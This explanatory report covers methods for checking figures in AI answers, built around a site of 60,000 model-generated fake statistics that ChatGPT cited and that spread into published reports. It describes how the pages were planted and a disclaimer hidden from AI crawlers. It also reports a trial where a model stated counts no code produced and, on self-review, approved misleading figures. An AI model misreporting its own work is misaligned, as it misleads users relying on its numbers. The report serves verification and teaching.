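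Yesilyurt works for Peec AI, which he joined in June, after launching the site. Peec AI sells tools for tracking how often brands appear in AI answers, so it gains if companies believe that AI search matters and that they can influence it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie*, points out that Yesilyurt's article ends with advice on preparing real statistics pages for language models.

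### Tens of thousands of pages for about $50

Yesilyurt's account of the launch, *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (2026), describes how the pages were made. A program combined 300 topics in marketing and web technology with 200 countries to make 60,000 pairs, such as search-marketing budgets in Brazil. For each pair, it prompted GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, for "2026 projections based on industry trends". Every page had five key statistics, three paragraphs of analysis, and two questions with answers.

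The October account gives 50,000 pages, GPT-4.1 as the model and a cost of about $30, plus $20 for 15,000 list articles added later. The differences between the accounts hardly matter here, because even the lower page count means 250,000 figures at five statistics a page.

Yesilyurt calls every number fake and says he never checked any of them. A few could still be right, by luck or because the model recalled a real value. But nobody had run a survey or consulted a register for any of them, so readers had no reason to believe any particular figure.

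The homepage had a notice saying the site was an experiment. Yesilyurt hid the notice from AI crawlers by encoding its text, so it appeared only when a browser ran a script. The experiment therefore can't show whether ChatGPT would have avoided the site if it had received the notice. Someone who followed a citation to a statistics page could also have missed the notice on the homepage.

Google listed almost the whole site within a week, then nearly stopped showing it after two updates to its search system. ChatGPT selects pages differently. According to Yesilyurt, it turns the user's prompt into several searches, collects candidate pages from its search sources and its own cache, ranks them again and opens a few. The pages it opens can still include one that Google hardly shows.

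AI tools don't always repeat planted material. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four search tools cited one invented concept within a week, but that the researchers' attempts with other topics mostly failed. The problem extends beyond statistics. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, chatbots presented a made-up medical condition as real.

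### What the visits and links measure

| Measure | Count | Tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from all bots in 30 days | over 600,000 | Cloudflare | What each bot did with the page |
| Requests from ChatGPT-User in 30 days | about 72,000 | Cloudflare | Whether the answer used a figure from the page |
| Visits from ChatGPT since March | over 10,000 | Google Analytics | How many people came, and whether they believed the page |
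| Other domains linking to the site | over 330 | Ahrefs and Semrush | Whether the linking page repeats a figure |

ChatGPT-User is the program that opens web pages while ChatGPT is answering someone. It made 72,000 requests, about 100 an hour, which was 12% of the bot traffic. In a three-hour sample just after the launch, Yesilyurt had counted one request from ChatGPT-User and more than 5,200 from GPTBot, which collects text for training OpenAI's models.

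Any program can claim to be ChatGPT-User, so the name in a server log is weak evidence of a real request. In Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake*, the owner of another new site found that only 6 of 33 supposed visits by AI assistants were real. HUMAN Security, a company that sells protection against bots, found that 5.7% of requests were fake in the AI crawler traffic it observed. If 81.8% of StateGlobe's requests were fake, about 13,000 in the month were real. If 5.7% were fake, about 68,000 were real. The higher number is more likely, since 33 visits to one site are a tiny sample. At the launch, Yesilyurt also compared the addresses of OpenAI's bots with the company's published list.

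Even a real request doesn't mean that a user received a false figure. ChatGPT may open several pages for one answer and use nothing from most of them, and Yesilyurt says some of his pages may not always load. Some of the questions may have come from software that monitors AI answers. Nobody has counted how many people received an invented number, and the request logs can't be used to count them because they don't contain the answers.

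The 10,000 visits are better evidence that people saw the site in an answer, because ChatGPT had to show a link before anyone could click it. If both rates held steady over the seven months, there was about one visit for every 50 requests from ChatGPT-User. Most people who received an answer drawn from the site probably never visited it.

Yesilyurt also tracked a few prompts in Peec AI's own tool, where StateGlobe ranked second for visibility on 7 October, behind the statistics company Statista. He chose the prompts, so the ranking is weak evidence of how often the site appears for ordinary questions. Outsiders with access to Ahrefs or Semrush could check the link count, but the Cloudflare and Google Analytics data are private.

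### Invented figures in published reports

In *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable*, Yesilyurt (2026) lists four publications that used the invented numbers he had published: an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic paper, an Indian business publication and a report by a Canadian community of influencers.

Yesilyurt is the only source for this. Cornelißen notes that he doesn't name the paper or the financial group, so readers can't check which figures they used or whether a conclusion depended on them. It is also uncertain how each writer found the site. They most likely found it through ChatGPT, since Google rarely showed it, but Google did list the pages in the first weeks.

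Yesilyurt calls the process "citation laundering". A chatbot repeats a number from a web page, a writer puts it in a report, and the next writer cites the report. The number is no better supported than before, but in his words "every citation made it look more trustworthy". Someone who sees the number in a bank's research note may never learn that it came from StateGlobe.

Better-known scandals over AI-written reports have mostly concerned references. For Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* (2025), reporters checked 148 references to academic articles and found that 14 of the articles did not exist. They could not find or verify at least 14 of another 32 references to reports, policy documents and news articles. Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI* (2026) also includes a warning from the AI-detection company GPTZero about invented citations.

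A figure with a nonexistent reference is unsupported but may still be right, because a model can attach an invented reference to a real number. StateGlobe's pages, by contrast, exist and contain the cited numbers, but the numbers aren't based on any data. An editor who only checked that every reference existed would have caught the World Bank report's 14 missing articles but none of Yesilyurt's figures.

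### Why the number passes the other checks

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a StateGlobe page states that Brazilian companies spend 34% of their marketing budgets on search, and a chatbot repeats the figure with a link. The answer passes the rounding test because its figure matches the one on the page. Recomputation doesn't apply because the answer contains no calculation. If the chatbot finds the same page 20 times, it gives 34% each time, so the SelfCheckGPT score and the entropy are both zero. A second chatbot that finds the page will also give 34%.

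Tests for figures that a model invented also find nothing, because this chatbot copied its source accurately. Even a program that marks figures as verified could mark this one, since the figure would match the program's record if that record came from StateGlobe. The usual remedy is to look up the official figure, which would easily expose a false population for Brazil. But statistical agencies publish no figures for many marketing topics, so there may be nothing to compare a false search budget with.

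The case also shows a problem with defining a fabrication as a figure that matches no published value. Yesilyurt's numbers matched no published value when the model wrote them, but they became published values when he put them online. The definition remains useful only if "published value" means one that somebody measured or estimated by a method they can describe. By that standard, the 34% is still a fabrication, which the chatbot repeated from its source.

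These numbers could also outlast the website. GPTBot made more than 29,000 requests in the first 12 hours. If OpenAI trained a model on the pages, the model could later recall a figure without searching or giving a link. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a figure recalled this way would be harder to trace than one from a cited page.

### Who collected it, how and for what date

The remaining check is to find who collected the data. This often fails even when nobody has planted false statistics. In *Zombie Stats*, Grenfell (2026) put 200 questions to five AI assistants and traced 1,285 of the statistics they cited towards their origin. Fewer than half led to a study with the same finding. The rest weren't necessarily invented, because a trail can also end at a deleted page or at a study whose result someone changed in the retelling. The questions all asked for numbers, and Grenfell's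 employer, Trakkr, also sells AI-search tracking.

A checker starts with the cited page and looks for the name of whoever collected the data. If the page credits another page, the checker opens that one, and continues until reaching the original survey or register. This is necessary even when the page republishing the figures belongs to a reputable site. If a page says only "according to a study" and doesn't name the study, the checker can't trace the figure any further from there.

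The next step is to find out how the producer got the number. A survey should state whom it questioned, how many people or companies answered, when they answered and what they were asked. A register, such as a national record of births, should have an office that maintains it and rules on who must report. For the 18,540 births in the made-up region, the producer would be the registration office, and the checker could ask whether the count includes late registrations.

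It also helps to ask whether anyone could have afforded to collect the data. To estimate a percentage to within 5 points, at the usual 95% confidence level, a simple random survey needs about

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384

responses. A survey for StateGlobe would have needed that many in each of 200 countries, or about 77,000 companies, each answering questions on 300 topics. A project of that size would have a known sponsor and a long description of its methods. Cornelißen gives similar advice, to distrust sites with thousands of figures on every country and topic, because that format is the cheapest to generate.

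Checking the date can be faster. Yesilyurt generated his pages by early March 2026 and asked the model for projections for 2026. A figure for all of 2026 that appears in March of that year can't be a measurement. At best it is a forecast, and the checker should then ask who made it and with what forecasting model. Even if the forecast were genuine, citing it as an observed share would be wrong.

Finally, the checker has to compare the producer's wording with the claim, because a real study may have measured something else. In Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment*, for example, a marketing agency tried to correct AI answers that mentioned its "high account manager turnover". It published its staff retention rate of 79.2%, and Perplexity cited the figure the same day. The producer is known, but it has an interest in the result. The rate also covers the whole team, so it doesn't directly measure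 turnover among account managers.

### When many pages have one source

All five assistants in Grenfell's study gave the statistic that 44% of salespeople give up after one follow-up attempt, but Grenfell could not find a study it came from. Their agreement shows that the number is common on the web, but it would be evidence that the number is right only if the pages they used were based on separate data.

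A little probability makes the difference clear. Let a be the chance that a source publishes a particular figure if the figure is right, and b the chance that it does so if the figure is wrong. Then n independent sources that publish it multiply the odds that it is right by

(a/b)ⁿ.

If a survey is 10 times as likely to report a figure when it is right as when it is wrong, a/b is 10, and three independent surveys that agree raise the odds that the figure is right from even to 1,000 to 1. One survey and two pages that copied it raise the odds only to 10 to 1, because the copies add no data. An invented figure barely depends on the truth, so a/b is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Even if all 330 domains that link to StateGlobe repeated one of its figures, the figure would be no more likely to be right.

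AI search tools may not distinguish independent sources from copies of a single source. The complaint about Seer came from one 2018 review that several directories had copied, and the phrase appeared 67 times in AI answers to prompts about the company. Seer attributes this to the models treating the copies as corroboration. *The AI Slop Loop*, by lilyraynyc, describes another case, in which a search specialist asked Perplexity for recent news and received details of a Google update that had never happened. Both citations led to AI-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs, and the story had spread from site to site. She knew at once that the answer was wrong because she followed Google's updates closely.

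Two surveys of the same question rarely get exactly the same percentage, and even more rarely describe it in the same words, so an exact match between pages suggests that they share a source. A shared misprint or wrong year is stronger evidence. The checker can sort the pages by date and follow their links back to see whether they all lead to one page. If they do, only that page needs checking, however many others repeat the figure.

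If the search doesn't turn up who produced a figure, the safest course is to leave it out. Adding "reportedly" doesn't help, because the next writer can drop the word and keep the number. Cornelißen suggests that teams preparing business cases use a figure only if someone has opened its primary source. With StateGlobe, that person would also have to notice that the page doesn't identify who collected the data.

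## Which check catches which error

Each check in the earlier cases catches some errors and misses others. Tracing a figure to whoever collected it would have exposed StateGlobe's invented percentages, but it would not have corrected ChatGPT's lottery odds, because lottery odds are calculated rather than collected.

| Check | Fabrication | Low-precision value | Arithmetic error | Wrong-series error |
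|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking repeatedly | Catches it if the figure changes from answer to answer | Catches it only if the answers vary by more than the tolerance | Catches a slip that varies | Usually misses it |
| Matching to the source text | Catches it, unless the source invented the figure | Catches it | Flags any result that isn't in the text, right or wrong | Misses it if the checker compares only numbers |
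| Looking up the official figure | Catches it where an official figure exists | Catches it | Catches it only if an agency publishes the result | Catches it if the checker looks up what the user asked about |
| Rounding test | Catches it unless the guess was lucky | Catches it | Catches it if the slip affects the digits shown | Misses it when both series round to the same value |
| Recomputation | Misses it | Misses it if the checker reuses the rounded inputs | Catches it | Misses it |
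| Tracing the producer | Catches it, even on a published page | Leads to the exact figure | Misses it | Catches it if the producer describes what it measured |

The rounding test compares a figure with a published one, so it always follows a lookup. It shows that a figure is wrong but not why. Recomputation catches only one of the four errors, but it almost always catches that one. Asking repeatedly is the least reliable check, though it is the only one that needs neither a source nor a calculation.

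### An order of work

1. Write down the exact series, place, date and unit that the question calls for, and the edition if the agency revises its figures.
2. Look up each input in the official source, or in the document if the answer summarises one. If no official body publishes the input, trace it to its producer.
3. Apply the rounding test to each input, and to the result if someone publishes it.
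4. Recompute the result from the inputs in the answer. If those were wrong or too coarse, recompute it from the official ones as well.
5. Ask the model again only if there is no source to look up.

The checker identifies the data series first, because searching for the number alone may turn it up in a real table of something else, as with the 9.6% in Google's summary of UK growth.

The inputs are checked before the calculation because recomputing with an invented input gives the same result as the answer and makes it look confirmed. The rounding test comes before recomputation so that the checker can tell imprecise inputs from a mistake in the division. A checker who finds a wrong input should still finish the list, since the answer may also contain an arithmetic mistake.

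Asking the model the same question again comes last because it is the easiest check, and a checker who sees the same answer twice might stop there. If no source exists for the figure, identical answers still don't prove that it is right.

### India's share of the world's population

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what share of the world's people lived in India in 2024. The natural reference is the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, which gives population estimates and projections for 237 countries or areas. The UN Population Division still presents this edition as the current one. The checker therefore writes down "people living in India as a percentage of people living in the world, mid-2024, 2024 edition."

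Worldometer's *India Population (LIVE)* reproduces the figures from that edition, and the share is

1,450,935,791 / 8,161,972,572 = 17.78%.

Worldometer republishes UN data, so a careful checker would confirm both numbers in the UN's own data portal. They agree with the rounded figures in news reports of the edition. *Growing or shrinking?* (Foxen, 2024), a UN News article, gives a world population of nearly 8.2 billion, and Husain, writing for the Malaysian news agency Bernama, gives 1.45 billion for India. The ten-digit numbers are demographers' estimates, not counts of every person, so "17.8%" is precise enough for most purposes.

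Here is one made-up answer for each type of error:

| Answer | Error | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.52 billion of 8.16 billion, or 18.6% | Fabrication | Looking up India's population |
| 1.45 billion of 8.2 billion, or 17.7% | Low-precision value | Rounding test on the share |
| 1.451 billion of 8.162 billion, or 17.2% | Arithmetic error | Recomputation |
| 1.41 billion of 8.16 billion, or 17.3% | Wrong-series error | Fixing the place, then looking up India |

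The 18.6% survives recomputation, because 1.52 divided by 8.16 really is 18.6%. Only the lookup shows that India's population was 1.45 billion.

The 17.7% is harder to catch because both inputs pass the rounding test and the division is right. The share fails the test, since it is 0.08 points from the published 17.78% and the limit is 0.05. With inputs of 1.45 and 8.2, the true share could be between 17.5% and 17.9%, so they support only "about 18%". Using one more digit in the world total corrects the share, since 1.45 divided by 8.16 is 17.8%.

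In the arithmetic error example, both inputs match the official figures, but a calculator returns 17.8%. The checker should write the formula from the question rather than copy the model's, because a model that divided India's population by that of the rest of the world would get 21.6%, and a checker using the same formula would too.

The 1.41 billion in the last answer is a real UN figure, but Husain gives it as the population of China. A checker who searched for "1.41 billion" and "India" could still find support for it, because NE Herald's *World population projected to touch 8.09 billion on January 1, 2025* reports US Census Bureau estimates of 1.41 billion for India in 2024 and 8.09 billion for the world at the start of 2025. Those figures give a share of 17.4%. An answer that named the Census Bureau would be defensible, but its figure would not be the UN's.

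Some wrong-series errors don't change the number. India's share in 2025 is also 17.78% in Worldometer's table, so an answer taken from the wrong row would pass every numerical check. The error does no harm unless someone also copies the population from that row.

Near misses also occur on real websites. *Most Populated Countries in the World 2026* cites the same UN edition but gives India 17.9% of the world's population in 2024, which fails the rounding test. That share implies a world population between 8.08 and 8.13 billion. The page also gives China 1.42 billion people and a 17.5% share, which implies a total between 8.06 and 8.17 billion. A total of about 8.1 billion would explain both shares. Someone may have cut 8.16 billion to 8.1 instead of rounding it to 8.2, or used the total for another date. The 17.9% would be a low-precision value in the first case and a wrong-series error in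 the second, but the correction is the same.

### Programs that judge numerical claims

Researchers have tried to automate the whole checking process for claims that politicians make or that circulate on social media. *QUANTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,514 claims with numbers or dates that 45 fact-checking organisations had already judged. It sorts their verdicts into "True", "False" and "Conflicting" (partly right).

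One of the false claims was that American families earning $86,000 would pay an average of $794 more in tax under a Republican plan. The $794 was a real estimate, but it was the average only for the 8 million households that would pay more, out of nearly 122 million in the lower three fifths of the income range. A program that only looked for "$794" in the evidence would have passed the claim.

The usual measure in this research is the F1 score. For each verdict, precision P is the share of claims given that verdict that deserved it, and recall R is the share of claims deserving it that received it. The score is

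F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Multiplied by 100, a perfect program scores 100.

The best program in *QUANTEMP* searched for evidence on the web and scored 58.32, compared with 24.21 for answering "False" every time. One model's score rose only from 57.12 to 62.85 when it received the fact-checkers' own written explanations in place of search results. Better searching would have solved only a small part of the problem, because the model often chose the wrong verdict even with the relevant explanation in its input.

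The numerical task then became part of CheckThat!, a yearly competition for fact-checking software. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of the ten teams in the English contest scored 59.54, not a statistically significant improvement on the 2024 result. The lowest English score, 25.57, is what a program would get by answering "False" to all 3,656 test claims. The best Spanish score was 50.34. The best Arabic score was 96.15, but the Arabic claims had only two possible verdicts, "True" and "False".

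That difference suggests that partly right claims cause much of the trouble, and results from 2026 point the same way. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a new format in which GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote 20 separate lines of reasoning, each with its own verdict, for each training claim. The teams' programs had to rank such reasoning by how well it led to the correct verdict, and then choose a verdict.

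*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) reports English F1 scores of 88.77 for "False" and 72.42 for "True", but only 12.74 for "Conflicting", and gives their average as 58.98. The three scores average 57.98, so at least one of the four numbers is wrong. This affects the comparison with the team's simpler program, which relied on word statistics and matching numbers and averaged 58.78. If the three separate scores are right, the simpler program was better at choosing verdicts.

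Splitting a claim into parts has helped programs search for evidence, but hurt when a program judged each part separately. In *QUANTEMP*, a program that turned each claim into several questions and searched for each one scored 57.12, compared with 52.48 for a search on the claim alone. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) later used the same idea to gather evidence roughly as a human fact-checker would. But when Sinha and Shrestha had their program judge the parts separately, its average fell to 55.79. Some of the drop may have come from training the program on parts labelled with the whole claim's verdict, so that the true half of a partly right claim was also labelled "Conflicting".

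A majority vote among repeated answers doesn't always help either. The competition's instructions, CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2*, include a sample claim about a photograph with 15 verdicts from a model. Nine were "False" and six were "Conflicting", which was the fact-checkers' verdict. In its reasoning, the model mostly noted that the evidence contained nothing about the photograph. Treating missing evidence as evidence against a claim is the same mistake as rejecting a birth rate because Data Commons returned nothing.

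Most of these programs used small or old models, so programs using current models may well do better. The claims are also harder to check than a typical figure in a chatbot's answer, because fact-checkers choose disputed ones. Comparing a figure for India's population with a named UN series, for example, is much easier.

### Noticing a wrong number without looking it up

Sometimes a model has to judge a number from the surrounding text alone. Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa tested this in *Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks to Analyze the Numerical Capabilities* (COLING 2025), using 5,000 passages from news headlines, scientific papers, Wikipedia, financial tweets and other texts. They copied each passage and used a program to change one number in the copy by adding or subtracting an amount, multiplying the number, or replacing it with one from another passage. The model then had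 to say whether the number was an error.

| | Changed numbers noticed | Correct numbers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 26% |
| People | 64% | 7% |

The percentages are calculated from the paper's table of results, which labels missed errors as "true negatives". The GPT-4 rates are for the January 2024 version, so they are out of date. The human judges assessed only 600 passages and could not search the internet.

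GPT-4 noticed more of the errors than people did, but it flagged correct numbers almost four times as often. People were right more often overall, at 78% against 74%. The models had more trouble with errors that required comparing a number with others in the passage, such as shares that add up to more than 100%, than with other errors that people could notice.

Human annotators found no clue that anything was wrong with about 30% of the changed numbers in a sample. Careful reading cannot expose a change from 17.8% to 17.9%, for example, so the rates above are a poor guide to errors this small. Catching them requires looking up the correct figure.

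### A model reviewing its own analysis

Asking a model to check its own work takes only one more prompt. KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* describes a small trial of this from September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its author, Nate Rosidi, runs a company that prepares people for data-science interviews. One file in the trial listed 40 orders with their order, shipping and arrival dates.

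The model's first answer contained three faults:

- It gave the average delivery time as 2.6 days, which is the time from shipping to arrival. Customers waited 6.09 days from the date of the order.
- It stated that 22 of 50 orders had arrived and 28 had not. The file had 40 orders, of which 18 had not arrived. No code had produced the 50 or the 28, though they were consistent with each other.
- It concluded that delivery was getting faster, from 3.2 days for orders in the first week to 1.0 in the third. But 7 of the 10 orders from the third week had not arrived yet, so the average included only the fast ones.

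Rosidi pasted the answer into a new session with the same file and asked the model to verify every number for a presentation to executives. The model corrected 50 to 40 and 28 to 18. It approved the delivery time and the trend, although it had just counted the 18 missing deliveries that made the trend misleading.

Rosidi treats the delivery time as wrong. "Delivery time" can also mean the time in transit, so the answer would have been acceptable with a clear label. Without one, it is a wrong-series error for anyone who wants to know how long customers wait. The trend is a different kind of error, because both averages were correct but should not have been compared.

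A second review made the answer worse. The original answer, about Olympic athletes, found that medallists were only 0.3 cm taller than other competitors and that height barely mattered, but it did not mention that height was missing for 226 of the file's 352 rows. The review missed this too. It ran no code, replaced one of the averages with a figure that Rosidi could not reproduce from any consistent grouping of the data, and concluded that taller athletes seemed to win more medals.

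Three small files are too few to show how often self-review works. But the pattern fits the table of checks, since a recount catches a wrong total but not the use of a wrong column. To catch a wrong column, a reviewer needs to know what each field means, as in the mutual fund experiments.

Matching the numbers in a model's written summary against the output of its code may also catch errors. In one run of the trial, on sales data, the model printed code without running it and then reported sales of "$3.68M". The file's total was 3,675.49, with no currency or unit.

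### What a flag is worth

A checker's value depends on how many of the figures are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 figures are wrong, and a checker catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the 900 correct ones. It flags 90 + 45 = 135 figures, and two thirds of them are wrong. It passes the other 865, and 10 of them are wrong.

In general, if p is the share of figures that are wrong, s the share of wrong figures that the checker flags and f the share of correct figures that it flags, then

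share of flagged figures that are wrong = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Sakamoto and colleagues' rates show how much f matters:

| Checker | Flagged | Wrong among the flagged | Wrong among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 135 | 90 (67%) | 10 of 865 |
| People in the test: 64% and 7% | 127 | 64 (50%) | 36 of 873 |
| GPT-4 in the test: 74% and 26% | 308 | 74 (24%) | 26 of 692 |

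With GPT-4's rates, three out of four flags would be false alarms. An editor would still save time by looking up only the 308 flagged figures instead of all 1,000, but deleting every flagged figure would remove 234 correct ones.

Flags also become less reliable as fewer figures are wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 figures are wrong, the first checker in the table flags about 59, and only 9 of those are wrong. People who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the flags, even though each remaining error is harder to find.

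A second checker can reduce either false alarms or missed errors, depending on how the editor uses it. Suppose it also catches 90% of wrong figures and flags 5% of correct ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first checker's. If the editor acts only on figures that both flag, false alarms fall from 45 to about 2, but missed errors rise from 10 to 19. If the editor acts on figures that either one flags, missed errors fall to 1, but false alarms rise to about 88. A model reviewing its own answer is unlikely to make independent mistakes, so it should help less than this.

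About 1.2% of the figures that the first checker passes are wrong, so a report that uses 50 of the passing figures has a 44% chance of containing at least one error.

### How much checking a figure deserves

A check is worth making when the damage it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. If c is the cost of the check and D the damage that an undetected error would do, that means

p × s × D > c.

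Suppose a lookup takes five minutes of someone's time, worth £2, one figure in ten is wrong, and the lookup catches 90% of the errors. The lookup is then worth doing if an error would cost more than about £22. That is the case for almost anyone who publishes the figure or spends money because of it, but not for someone settling an argument over dinner.

A reader with too many figures to check should start with the ones that a conclusion depends on. A quick way to find them is to change each figure by a plausible error and see whether the conclusion still holds. "More than a sixth of the world's people live in India" is true at 17.8% and would also be true at all four wrong answers in the table. But if a fund divided $1 billion among countries by population, using 17.7% would cost India about $770,000.

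For payments, medicine doses and legal documents, a person should do every check on the list and look up each input before seeing the model's figure. Otherwise they can mistake a slightly wrong figure, such as 17.9%, for the correct one.
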